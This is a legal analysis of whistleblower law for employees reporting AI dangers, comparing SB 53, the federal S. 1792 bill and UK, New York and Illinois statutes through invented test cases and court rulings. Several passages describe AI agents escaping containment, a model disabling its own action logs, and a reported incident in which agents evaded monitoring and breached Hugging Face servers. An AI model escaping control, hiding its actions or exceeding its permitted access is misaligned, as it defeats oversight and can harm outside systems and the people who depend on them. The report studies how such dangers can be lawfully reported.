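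Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill was before a different committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on it. In 2026 he turned to routes that avoid that committee. On 24 June he and Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democrat, submitted amendment SA 6115 to S. 4784, the annual defense authorization bill, apparently to attach the whistleblower protections to it. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment only by number and sponsor, among more than 200 submitted that day, and records that it was "ordered to lie on the table". The phrase means that the Senate received the amendment and could take it up later, and does not indicate a vote.

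In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but that any senator can block. The attempt evidently failed, since The Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Like the contractor bill, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, alone or as part of a larger bill.

### Other laws and drafts

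A broader House proposal also has a whistleblower section. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a discussion draft in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The contents list in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) gives section 113 the same heading as the main section of S. 1792, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Obernolte also co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so section 113 may well describe the danger in similar wording.

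The draft would block states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), this would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but not laws of general applicability. California's Labor Code § 1102.5 and New York's § 740 should therefore survive. SB 53's whistleblower chapter may not, because it applies only to frontier developers, though California could argue that it regulates how companies treat employees, not how they develop models. If the draft did displace the chapter and section 113 followed S. 1792, staff in California would lose SB 53's protection for reporting violations but gain protection for reporting dangers without having to meet a casualty threshold.

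New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, appears to have no whistleblower clause, but employees there can already report a substantial and specific danger under § 740. Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, they can also report breaches of it under that section. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act likewise protects reports of danger, whatever the state's frontier law, SB 315, provides. California's general statute does not protect reports of danger alone, so a special clause made more difference there than it would in New York or Illinois.

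| Ground | Who is covered | Is a breach of law needed? | Severity threshold | Likelihood wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger | employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | no | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "foreseeable and material risk" | in force |
| SB 53, violation | the same employees | yes, of the Transparency Act | none | none | in force |
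| S. 1792, danger | current and former employees and contractors of almost any business | no, but there must be a failure to respond | "substantial", with no figure | danger that AI "may pose" | pending on 5 November 2026 |
| S. 1792, security lapse | the same people | no | none | "could potentially allow" acquisition | pending on 5 November 2026 |
| New York § 740, danger | private-sector employees, former employees and some contractors | no | "substantial", with no figure | activity that "poses" a danger | in force |
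| Illinois Whistleblower Act, danger | employees | no | "substantial", with no figure | activity that "poses" a danger | in force |

### Arguments over a high threshold

In SB 53's findings, the California legislature said it wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The dangers it named were hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. These findings explain the limit to frontier developers better than they explain the 50-person threshold, because a law could exempt small companies and still protect a report that a large company's model might kill ten people.

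A better argument for the figure is that it keeps ordinary product disputes out of court. Staff at AI companies often disagree about which answers a model should refuse and when it is ready for release, and many of these disputes involve some danger to somebody. A high threshold lets managers settle most of them without fear of a lawsuit. It also limits when employees may take confidential information outside the company, which partly addresses the concern about trade secrets and dangerous knowledge. A broad law would also burden companies well outside the AI industry. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned in its article on S. 1792 that companies might have to revise their nondisclosure agreements, reporting channels and training.

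SB 53's threshold can also be defended on political grounds, because narrow protection that becomes law helps employees more than broad protection that doesn't. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened the working group whose report informed SB 53. S. 1792 has been pending since May 2025. But this is weak evidence that the threshold was necessary, because Newsom objected mainly to SB 1047's duties on developers, and New York and Illinois both enacted danger grounds without a numerical threshold.

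Those who want broader protection can object that employees rarely know how many people a fault will hurt. A tester can establish that a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but not whether an attack would injure 20 people or 20,000. That depends on the attacker, the weather and the hospitals, and the tester knows no more about these than anyone else. "Reasonable cause to believe" is a forgiving standard, but a company's lawyers can still dispute the number of people at risk, which has little to do with the fault itself.

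The threshold also excludes harm that is serious but spread out. The Legal 500 gives the example of chatbots that encourage users' delusions and can contribute to mental health crises. Such chatbots might affect thousands of people without any one incident injuring more than 50, and nothing the chatbots did would be on SB 53's list. Sayidali and colleagues report that the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had raised concerns about child safety. Those concerns would probably not qualify under SB 53's danger ground, however strong her evidence. She could at least have argued under S. 1792 that the company had failed to respond to a danger to public health.

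SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties in one incident looks severe compared with older law. Teresa Chambers won protection for reporting that two officers had to let drunk drivers go, which could never have met that test. AIWI's best-practice standard would protect reports of substantial danger without requiring a casualty figure. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a broad test with a restricted list of recipients, which would address secrecy more directly than a casualty count does. SB 53 already has such a list. It also limits the danger to three kinds of model behavior. That limit does more than the casualty figure to keep out product disputes, so California could probably lower the figure considerably without opening the courts to minor complaints about chatbots.

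The statute has no process for reconsidering the figure. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. From the same date, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information about covered employees' reports. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the companies had few such dangers or that few employees were confident of meeting the test.

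## Applying the tests to uncertain AI risks

AI staff who want to report a danger often have an estimate but no accident to point to. The four reports below, which are invented along with their figures, show how the UK health and safety ground, the US federal standard and SB 53's danger ground treat different kinds of estimate. In each case, assume that the law covers the employee, that she reports to her own managers and that the company dismisses her for it. The open question is whether the danger she described is enough for the law to protect her.

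No court or tribunal seems to have decided a case like any of these. An outcome is "settled" here if the statute's wording or an appellate ruling leaves little to dispute, and "arguable" if a competent lawyer could argue either side.

### Case 1: forty runs with an open connection

The evaluator who found the open network connection rehearsed the hacking test 20 times with her team, and an agent reached the open internet in 3 of the rehearsals. The company plans 40 full runs on the same setup. If each run has the same 15 percent chance of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.85⁴⁰, or about 99.85 percent. Twenty rehearsals is a small sample, so the true rate could be well below 15 percent, but at any rate above about 1.7 percent per run, an escape somewhere in the 40 runs is more likely than not.

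She also thinks that each escape has a 5 percent chance of endangering a person, for example because the agent breaks into a hospital's systems. Each run then has a 0.75 percent chance of endangering somebody (15 percent of 5 percent), and her numbers support three quite different claims:

| Claim | Probability over 40 runs |
|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet | 99.85% |
| An escape endangers somebody | about 26% |
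| Somebody is hurt | lower still, but she has no estimate |

Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, her information must tend to show that somebody's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". An agent on the internet does not by itself endanger anyone's health, so the 99.85 percent figure is not enough to meet this test. If a tribunal accepts her 5 percent figure and follows *Kraus* in requiring more than an even chance, she fails the test even on the exposure reading, which requires only that somebody will probably be in danger.

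Her best answer is that people can be in danger even when harm is unlikely. A patient who leans on a loose railing is in danger even if the railing holds. If 5 percent is the chance that an escaped agent disrupts a hospital, it corresponds to the chance that the railing gives way. On that view, people who depend on hospitals are in danger as soon as an agent with hacking skills escapes, so only the escape must be likely, and it is nearly certain. The company would reply that a patient on a balcony is in a particular dangerous place, while an agent on the internet might go anywhere and do nothing. This objection is reasonable and could decide the case. She can also point to the three rehearsal escapes. If an escape endangers people, their safety "has been" endangered already, and she doesn't need the word "likely".

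The wording of her memo could therefore decide the claim. The phrase "a 5 percent chance of endangering someone" attaches a low probability to the statutory word. She could describe the same facts without conceding that most escapes are safe by writing, "Agents escaped in 3 of 20 rehearsals, and an escaped agent could disable a hospital's systems."

She has a good case under the US federal standard. The escapes are not speculative, the runs are about to start, and the possible harm is serious. The company would say that 5 percent is too low. But in *Chambers*, the Merit Systems Protection Board protected the remark about officers who let drunk drivers go, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone.

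SB 53 fits her case less well. An agent that escapes its test environment has arguably evaded its developer's control, one of the model behaviors the statute lists, but nothing in her memo suggests that an escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If she could show that one in ten of the dangerous escapes might hurt that many, the 40 runs would carry about a 3 percent risk of a catastrophe, and she could argue that this risk is "foreseeable and material". Without evidence that an escape could do that much harm, she would probably lose.

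### Case 2: a chatbot that worsens delusions

An analyst compares users of her company's chatbot with similar users of the previous version and finds that the current version worsens delusions in 0.1 percent of its 10 million users, or 10,000 people. The comparison matters because some users would have delusions even without the chatbot, so a count of deluded users alone would not tend to show that the chatbot had harmed them.

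Her report easily meets the British test. People's health "is being" endangered, so she doesn't have to predict anything, and danger to any one of the 10,000 people would be enough. The company could dispute her comparison, but she would not lose protection for a reasonable mistake about it.

Under the US federal standard, it would not help the company much to point out that the chatbot does no such harm to 99.9 percent of users, because the likelihood factor concerns whether the danger will result in harm, and this one already has. Most drivers on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway never had an accident either, and the Federal Circuit still protected the police chief's disclosure that accidents had increased. Gantt thinks a similar disclosure, that AI models can contribute to psychotic episodes, would "certainly" concern a substantial and specific danger to public health. He is discussing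 S. 1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, which uses the same phrase as the existing standard. He is probably right, although courts have not yet had to decide whether a conversation can be a danger of this kind.

SB 53 does not protect the analyst, even though the chatbot has harmed 200 times as many people as the statute's threshold. She could argue that releasing the faulty version was the single incident the statute requires, but she would still lose because worsening a delusion is not on the statute's list of model behaviors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticizes the law for leaving out harm to children's mental health.

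### Case 3: a 2 percent chance of a thousand deaths

A biosecurity tester finds that a new model gives amateurs step-by-step help in growing and spreading a pathogen. The company will release the model next month. She estimates a 2 percent chance that the release enables an attack that kills 1,000 people. Her estimate implies 20 expected deaths (2 percent of 1,000), the average toll per release if the company took the same gamble many times.

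If she had reported a fault certain to kill 20 people, the British ground and the US federal standard would both plainly cover her. It is much harder to tell whether they cover the report she actually made.

In Britain she fails on the harm reading, because probably nobody will be hurt. On the exposure reading she is in the same position as the maintenance worker with the loose railing, who also put the chance of an accident at 1 in 50, because the release will almost certainly go ahead and expose people to the risk. The company's best reply is that the Act requires danger to an "individual", and 20 expected deaths in a country of 70 million give each person a risk of about 1 in 3.5 million. She can answer that the Act says "any individual", that she need not say which one, and that a danger should still count when it is spread over a whole country. The exposure reading is the better one,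 so she should probably win, but the argument about individual risk is a serious one.

The US federal standard is the hardest for her to meet. A 2 percent chance is "improbable" in the ordinary sense, and under *Chambers* the number of possible deaths may not make up for that.

The Senate committee's example of the reactor engineer counts against such a strict reading. Reactor designers must show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years, according to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). Suppose a cooling fault makes a meltdown ten times as likely as that limit allows, or 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of a meltdown in 40 years of operation is then about 4 percent. An engineer who reported the fault would be warning of a meltdown that would probably never happen, but Congress clearly wanted to hear such warnings.

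Requiring harm to be probable also works badly over many decisions. If companies make 50 releases like this one, the chance of at least one attack is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), with 1,000 expected deaths. If one tester warned about each release and courts judged each report separately, they would protect none of the 50 testers.

But courts cannot simply multiply the probability by the number of deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, 400 times as many as in the tester's case. Almost anyone can claim a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and nobody can show that the figure is wrong. If courts went by expected deaths alone, employees with the least evidence could have the strongest claims. It makes more sense to ask what evidence supports an estimate, and the tester can point to the model's answers.

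SB 53 suits this report best, though it is the hardest of the three laws to satisfy in other respects. A "foreseeable and material risk" need not be probable, 1,000 deaths is far above the threshold, and expert-level help with a biological weapon is on the list. She would have to show that such help is not already publicly available in much the same form, and the company could dispute whether 2 percent is "material". Her protection also depends on the kind of weapon. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that an earlier draft of SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported that a model gave extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. The enacted list still covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a 2 percent chance of 1,000 deaths from ordinary bombs would probably fall outside the danger ground.

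### Case 4: a warning of extinction

A researcher writes to her company's leaders that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that the company should stop building it. She doesn't name a system or say how or when extinction might happen.

She will almost certainly lose under all three laws. A British tribunal would probably find that her report has too little factual content to satisfy *Kilraine*. In the United States, Chambers lost with a much more detailed prediction about the national monuments. Extinction far exceeds SB 53's threshold, and a model evading control is one of the risks the law lists, but she would still have to show a *specific* danger arising from her own company's activities.

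Experts give very different estimates of AI risk, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. This disagreement helps the researcher show that her belief is reasonable, since a sensible observer could agree with the more pessimistic experts, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. She might do better in Britain if she gave an estimate based on her own experiments, because in the *Western Union* case the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted a sales manager's estimates as information.

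It is hard to fault the law for not protecting this letter. She told her managers nothing new about the company, and a rule that protected her would protect almost any objection to working on AI.

| Report | UK health and safety ground | US federal standard | SB 53 danger ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents escaped in 3 of 20 rehearsals | arguable, probably protected | arguable, probably protected | arguable, probably not protected without evidence of scale |
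| 2. Chatbot worsens delusions in 10,000 users | protected, close to settled | probably protected, though no court has considered a chatbot | not protected, settled by the wording |
| 3. Release with a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths | arguable, depends on the exposure reading | arguable, the least certain result in the table | probably protected if the weapon is on the list, but "material" is arguable |
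| 4. General warning of extinction | not protected, close to settled | not protected, settled | not protected, close to settled |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI staff had information much like the evaluator's in the summer of 2026. In late May an internal team saw AI agents reach the internet from a test environment meant to keep them off it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents moving through the network with the help of an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

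The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days later. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

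Suppose that OpenAI had dismissed an engineer after she wrote to her managers on 28 June that agents had twice got around their controls and that the company should stop the evaluation. Her report would have been strong on likelihood, where most reports about AI are weak. The agents had already reached the internet, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". Her memo would also have been specific, since it would have named the evaluation and the fault.

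She would have had difficulty connecting the fault to health or safety. OpenAI and the press describe damage to computers, credentials and code. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which considers whether European law required a report of the attack, treats it as having caused no physical damage. A British tribunal would therefore have asked whether the engineer had people in mind when she wrote her memo, and her claim would probably have failed if the memo discussed only Hugging Face's servers. If she had explained that the agents were choosing their own targets and might reach a hospital next, she would have had an arguable case.

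The American phrase "public safety" is a little broader. She could have argued that software breaking into other companies' computers threatens the public much as a burglar does, whether or not anyone is injured. California has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public*. SB 53's danger ground would have been a poor fit. The agents' behavior was on the law's list, but she had little reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

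A court should judge her belief by what she knew on 28 June. The later attack would corroborate her warning, but she would deserve the same protection if the agents had done nothing more. Her case could be much weaker if she had not heard about the May escapes, because her memo would then have rested on one alert that her colleagues had already examined and judged tolerable.

S. 1792 would have suited her case better than any law now in force. The decision to continue after the June alert would probably count as a failure to respond. She would still have had to show the danger, but she could have cited a danger to national security as well as to safety.

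### What makes a report more specific

The engineer and the extinction researcher may be equally worried about losing control of AI, but the engineer has a much better claim to protection because her report contains details that somebody could check. Four kinds of detail strengthen such a claim the most.

**A named system.** A report that identifies the model, the test or the network gives someone a thing to inspect or switch off.

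The report should explain how the fault could hurt a person, in as few steps as the facts allow. Employees often leave out the last step because they think it is obvious. In the Hugging Face example, the last step is how a hacked server could harm a patient or someone else who depends on it.

The statement "agents escaped in 3 of 20 rehearsals" counts as information, while "containment is unreliable" may be a bare allegation. Raw test results are also safer to report than a single overall probability, which the employer can attack as a guess or quote as an admission that harm is unlikely.

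A disclosure is stronger if it says when the danger could arise, such as at a release next month or in a series of runs that starts on Monday. The Federal Circuit gives much more weight to near harm, and in Britain a date helps to show that people will probably be exposed.

The extinction researcher could use all four if her work gave her the facts. Suppose she found that a model had switched off the logs that record its actions in 12 of 200 tests, and that from 1 March the company would let this model run experiments on dangerous viruses in an automated laboratory without a person checking each step. Reporting this would have a reasonable chance of protection under any of the three laws, although under SB 53 she would need grounds to think more than 50 people were at risk. She could still add that she fears extinction. The Board in *Chambers* protected some general statements because specific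 ones supported them.

Details help only if they are true. An employee who invents a date or a percentage to sound more precise lets the employer argue that she did not reasonably believe her report. She is better off stating what she does not know and why she could not find out.

### Protecting disclosures that lower the risk

Some people who work on AI will never have these details because they are worried about systems that do not exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse considers what protection staff would need if the US government took over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. She finds the "substantial and specific danger" standard in the contractor statutes promising, but warns that such a danger may be hard to prove when nobody can predict what form an AI risk will take or when it will arrive.

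She suggests that Congress consider a broader test, which she credits to H. Wu's 2025 paper *AI Whistleblowers*. The test would protect an employee who reasonably believes that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. An employee could then report a danger without showing how likely it is.

The new test would help the biosecurity tester in Case 3 most. She might reasonably believe that warning the government would lead to better safeguards and cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, saving 10 expected lives. She would not have to argue about whether 2 percent is "improbable". The test would do less for the analyst in Case 2, because a chatbot that gradually worsens many people's delusions may not be a "catastrophic incident". Congress would therefore have to keep the danger test alongside the new one, or some well-documented reports of ordinary harm would lose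 protection.

The proposal sets no minimum reduction in risk, which is a serious weakness. A disclosure that lowers a risk from 2 percent to 1.99 percent would count as reducing it. The extinction researcher could say that her letter might make the company's leaders slightly more careful, and it would be hard to prove that belief unreasonable. Managers would have little idea which complaints the law protected, and courts could not check the claimed reduction afterward, since a catastrophe that does not happen is consistent with almost any estimate.

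The test also depends on what the recipient will do. A tester knows how a model behaves but may know nothing about how a regulator handles reports. If she expects her manager to ignore her, she may not believe that telling him lowers the risk, so an employee at an irresponsible company could have a weaker claim than one at a careful company. A danger test avoids this problem because it concerns only the hazard.

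The proposal does, however, deal sensibly with dangerous information. An employee who publicly posted a model's instructions for growing a pathogen could hardly claim to have made a catastrophe less likely, but under a bare danger test she might claim to have revealed a danger. The proposal protects trade secrets much less well, since a disclosure that slightly lowers a risk can also give a competitor valuable methods.

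Congress could fix the test by requiring a *material* reduction in risk and some factual basis for the estimate, and by protecting only reports to a designated office. The test would then work much like a danger test with a lower threshold for likelihood, and lawmakers could write that kind of danger test directly instead. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) describes one version, which would use SB 53's "foreseeable material risk" without the list of model behaviors. The tester would then have the same protection whether the model helped with pathogens or with ordinary bombs.

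A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover people who in good faith provide "credible information" about activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction". Its examples are concrete, such as concealed chips and undeclared data centers. The researcher's letter might not qualify even under this rule, which was written for extinction risks, because it identifies no activity that anyone could investigate.

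A "foreseeable and material" test without SB 53's list, and with a lower casualty figure, looks like the best of these options for AI. It would protect the tester and probably the evaluator, and the existing wording on substantial and specific danger could still protect the analyst. The extinction researcher would remain unprotected until she had something more to report. Employees would still sometimes reveal confidential information about dangers that never materialize, and the harm to companies would depend largely on who may receive the reports.

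## Choosing the recipient and defending the report

A worker who clearly describes a serious danger can still lose protection by telling the wrong person. In British law, a report that meets section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* is a qualifying disclosure, but it becomes a protected disclosure only if the worker makes it in one of the ways set out in sections 43C to 43H. Most American statutes list the permitted recipients, and none of the lists that apply to private employers includes the press.

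### Recipients under the UK Act

A worker can tell her employer without meeting any further condition. The conditions increase as the recipient gets further from the company.

| Recipient | What the worker needs besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|
| Employer (43C) | nothing more |
| Someone else who is responsible for the problem (43C) | a reasonable belief that the problem is solely or mainly that person's conduct or legal responsibility |
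| Legal adviser (43D) | the report must be part of getting legal advice |
| Government minister (43E) | an employer appointed by ministers under legislation, or a body with members so appointed |
| Prescribed person (43F) | a reasonable belief that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information and any allegation are substantially true |
| Anyone else (43G) | the same belief in the truth, no aim of personal gain, one of three further conditions, and a disclosure that is reasonable in all the circumstances |
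| Anyone else, for an exceptionally serious failure (43H) | the same belief in the truth, no aim of personal gain, and a disclosure that is reasonable in all the circumstances |

An employer can also authorize a procedure for reporting concerns to someone outside the company, and a report under that procedure counts as a report to the employer. If a lab told its London staff that they could take safety concerns to the AI Security Institute, their reports would only have to meet the Act's easiest conditions for protection.

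A worker can tell her manager about information that only "tends to show" a danger. From section 43F onward, which includes reports to regulators, she must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true. This matters less if she reports only what she has seen. The evaluator knows that agents can reach the open internet from the test network. If she adds that they are going to attack a hospital, she is making an allegation and needs grounds for believing that too.

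#### Prescribed persons and AI

The government names prescribed persons in secondary legislation, and its guidance page *Whistleblowing* lists them with the matters each one handles. Ofcom, for example, takes reports about broadcasting. No listed body appears to cover AI as such, and the AI Security Institute does not appear to be listed. The government amends the list from time to time, so a worker needs the version in force on the day she reports.

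This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because most remits depend on the kind of harm, not the technology. The remit of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) includes risks to the public that arise from what people do at work. Testing AI agents is work, so the evaluator could reasonably believe that a risk to hospital patients falls within it. HSE explains that a worker who goes to a prescribed person does not have to raise the matter internally first or show that it is serious. However, a workplace safety regulator may not know what to do with a memo about AI agents. The AI Security Institute would know, but it is harder to tell safely.

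Members of Parliament may be a useful alternative, because the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014 makes them prescribed persons for any matter it assigns to another listed body. HSE's guidance still treats reports to MPs, like reports to the police or the media, as subject to the stricter rules. The Order should prevail, but a worker who tells her employer first will usually have a good argument under either the Order or the guidance.

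#### Wider disclosure

Suppose the government office that the London evaluator wrote to was the AI Security Institute. Unless her employer had authorized this, she would have to rely on section 43G and meet at least one of these conditions:

- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells the employer or a prescribed person
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that evidence will probably disappear if she tells her employer
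- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing

Her memo to management meets the last condition. The tribunal would then decide whether writing to the Institute was reasonable, considering who received the report, how serious the danger was and whether it was continuing. It would also consider what the company had done about the memo and whether she had followed the company's procedure. She has a good case on most of these points, since the Institute tests AI models for the government and the company carried on with its own tests.

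The tribunal must also consider whether the report broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else. For example, a lab may have promised to keep a customer's data secret, so the evaluator should leave that data out unless it is needed to explain the danger.

Sending the same memo to a journalist would meet the same condition, but it would be harder to call reasonable while a regulator had yet to answer. If a newspaper paid her for the story, the company could argue that she acted for personal gain, and acting for personal gain would rule out protection.

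Section 43H removes the three conditions when a failure is "exceptionally serious", a phrase the Act does not define. Most of the Act depends on what the worker reasonably believes, but section 43H requires that the failure *is* exceptionally serious, so a tribunal could rule against a worker who was reasonably mistaken about this. The biosecurity tester who estimates a 2 percent chance of 1,000 deaths could argue that this is serious enough, but the tribunal would look closely at whom she told.

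### Recipients under the American statutes

Federal employees have the widest choice of recipient because they may go to a reporter unless a secrecy exception in section 2302 applies. If one does, they may still tell an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal staff.

Employees of contractors have a closed list. Sections 4712 and 4701 protect a report to:

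- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing contracts or grants at the relevant agency
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

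A lab employee might first think of writing to someone who tests models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the list omits such officials. They do not normally manage contracts, so a report to them may not count, while the same letter to the Commerce Department's inspector general would. Telling a manager poses a different problem, because the manager must be responsible for dealing with "misconduct", and a dangerous fault may involve none. An employee who also writes to the company's compliance office gives the company less to dispute.

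New York's Labor Law § 740 protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a "public body", which includes legislatures, courts, law enforcement and government agencies at every level, so the Center would qualify. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. She does not have to do this if, for example, the public faces an imminent and serious danger, or she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The New York evaluator told her manager first and the tests continued, so she probably meets this requirement. Section 740 also protects an employee who objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it.

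Illinois protects reports to a government or law enforcement agency and to a supervisor, officer or board member of the employer. It does not require the employee to tell the company first. Neither state protects a report made only to a journalist, and SB 53's list of recipients also omits journalists.

### The air marshal and the secrecy rules

In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its air marshals about a possible plot to hijack planes. Soon afterward it sent them a text message canceling overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, thought this was dangerous and broke a law on guarding high-risk flights. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and calling the inspector general's office didn't help. He then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested when the story appeared, and the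 TSA reversed its decision within a day.

The agency later discovered that MacLean was the source and dismissed him in 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", which its regulations forbid staff to disclose. Section 2302 excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", so in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court had to decide whether the regulations removed his protection.

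The Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section, so "law" alone did not include an agency's regulations. The government also relied on the statute requiring the TSA to write the regulations, but the Court replied that this statute did not itself prohibit any disclosure and left the agency to decide what should be secret. Justice Sotomayor dissented because she thought a statute requiring an agency to forbid disclosures amounted to a prohibition.

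The government raised the serious practical objection that the secrecy of flight security would depend on the judgment of about 60,000 TSA employees. The Court acknowledged the concern but said that it was for Congress or the President to address. The ruling did not decide whether the text message showed a danger. That question went back to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and MacLean returned to work later in 2015.

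After *MacLean*, a disclosure doesn't lose protection under section 2302 because an agency's regulation or internal policy forbids it. But a disclosure to the press, at least, is unprotected if the information is classified under an executive order on defense or foreign affairs, or if a statute itself forbids the disclosure, as the law on the confidentiality of tax returns does.

AI evaluators in government may face the Trade Secrets Act, whose effect is less certain. The Act makes it a crime for federal staff to reveal companies' trade secrets unless the law authorizes it. If a tester gave a newspaper a lab's confidential results, her agency could argue that the Act specifically prohibited the disclosure. She could reply that the whistleblower law authorized it, though that argument is somewhat circular. Reporting to the inspector general would be much safer.

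*MacLean* does little to protect staff at the labs themselves. The ruling protected a federal air marshal who had told a reporter, but the statutes that cover private employers don't protect disclosures to reporters.

### Confidentiality agreements

Almost everyone at an AI lab has signed a confidentiality agreement. In Britain, section 43J prevents such an agreement from blocking a protected disclosure. It also applies to a settlement that a worker signs on leaving, so a lab cannot use one to bind her not to report a danger that she could otherwise lawfully report.

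The agreement remains binding for everything else. The evaluator can send her memo to a prescribed person despite the confidentiality clause. If she sends it to a friend at another lab and cannot satisfy section 43G, the clause applies and the company can dismiss her for breaking it. Section 43J covers only agreements with an employer, so an outside tester who signs a separate agreement with the lab may have to argue that the lab is also her employer. The Act's extended definition of "employer" sometimes allows this.

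American law varies more:

- Federal agencies may not enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless it states that employees keep their whistleblower rights.
- The ban on waivers in sections 4712 and 4701 protects contractors' employees who report danger. Procurement rules separately forbid contractors to use agreements that restrict reports of waste, fraud or abuse to investigators, but those rules do not mention danger.
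- New York's § 740 has no equivalent of section 43J. It forbids retaliation for a protected report, but it does not say what happens if the company sues over the agreement.

The New York evaluator also cannot count on the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which requires a suspected violation of law. She might still persuade a court that public policy prevents a company from enforcing silence about a serious danger, though that argument is easier to make when the employee has reported a crime.

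An agreement can discourage reports even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because few employees want to test it in court. In July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about staff agreements that may have deterred people from going to regulators. Whistleblower Network News reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had already filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

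### Proving that the report was the reason

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for reporting a danger. The evaluator's company says her performance was poor, and each law sets its own test for that explanation.

In Britain, a dismissal is unfair if a protected disclosure was the only or main reason for it. If the employee has worked long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, the employer must prove its reason for the dismissal. The required service is two years and is due to fall to six months in January 2027. An employee with less service must prove that the disclosure was the main reason. Even if the employer has to prove its reason and fails, the tribunal need not accept the employee's explanation, as the Court of Appeal held in *Kuzel v Roche Products* (2008).

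The test is easier to meet for punishments short of dismissal. A worker wins if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how the employer treated her, and the employer must show why it acted as it did (*Fecitt v NHS Manchester*, 2011). Workers who are not employees can use this test even when the company ends their contract. A freelance tester may therefore have less to prove than a permanent researcher dismissed over the same memo.

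A false performance record doesn't necessarily protect the employer from liability. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), an employee reported that colleagues were breaking the rules on customer discounts. Her manager then made it look as though she was performing poorly, and another manager, who believed this, dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the real reason for the dismissal was her disclosure, because the person who invented the excuse was senior to her.

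But an employer may punish conduct that is genuinely separate from the report. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer network to show that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for breaking in, not for reporting the weakness. *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022) went further. An auditor criticized a legal document and, in doing so, the competence of the bank's head of legal. The court accepted that the bank had dismissed her for the way she treated her colleague, although she had made protected disclosures in the same exchange. The objection is that almost any warning involves some criticism of a colleague, so an employer can usually find something to dislike in its manner. Tribunals are therefore supposed to look closely at such explanations.

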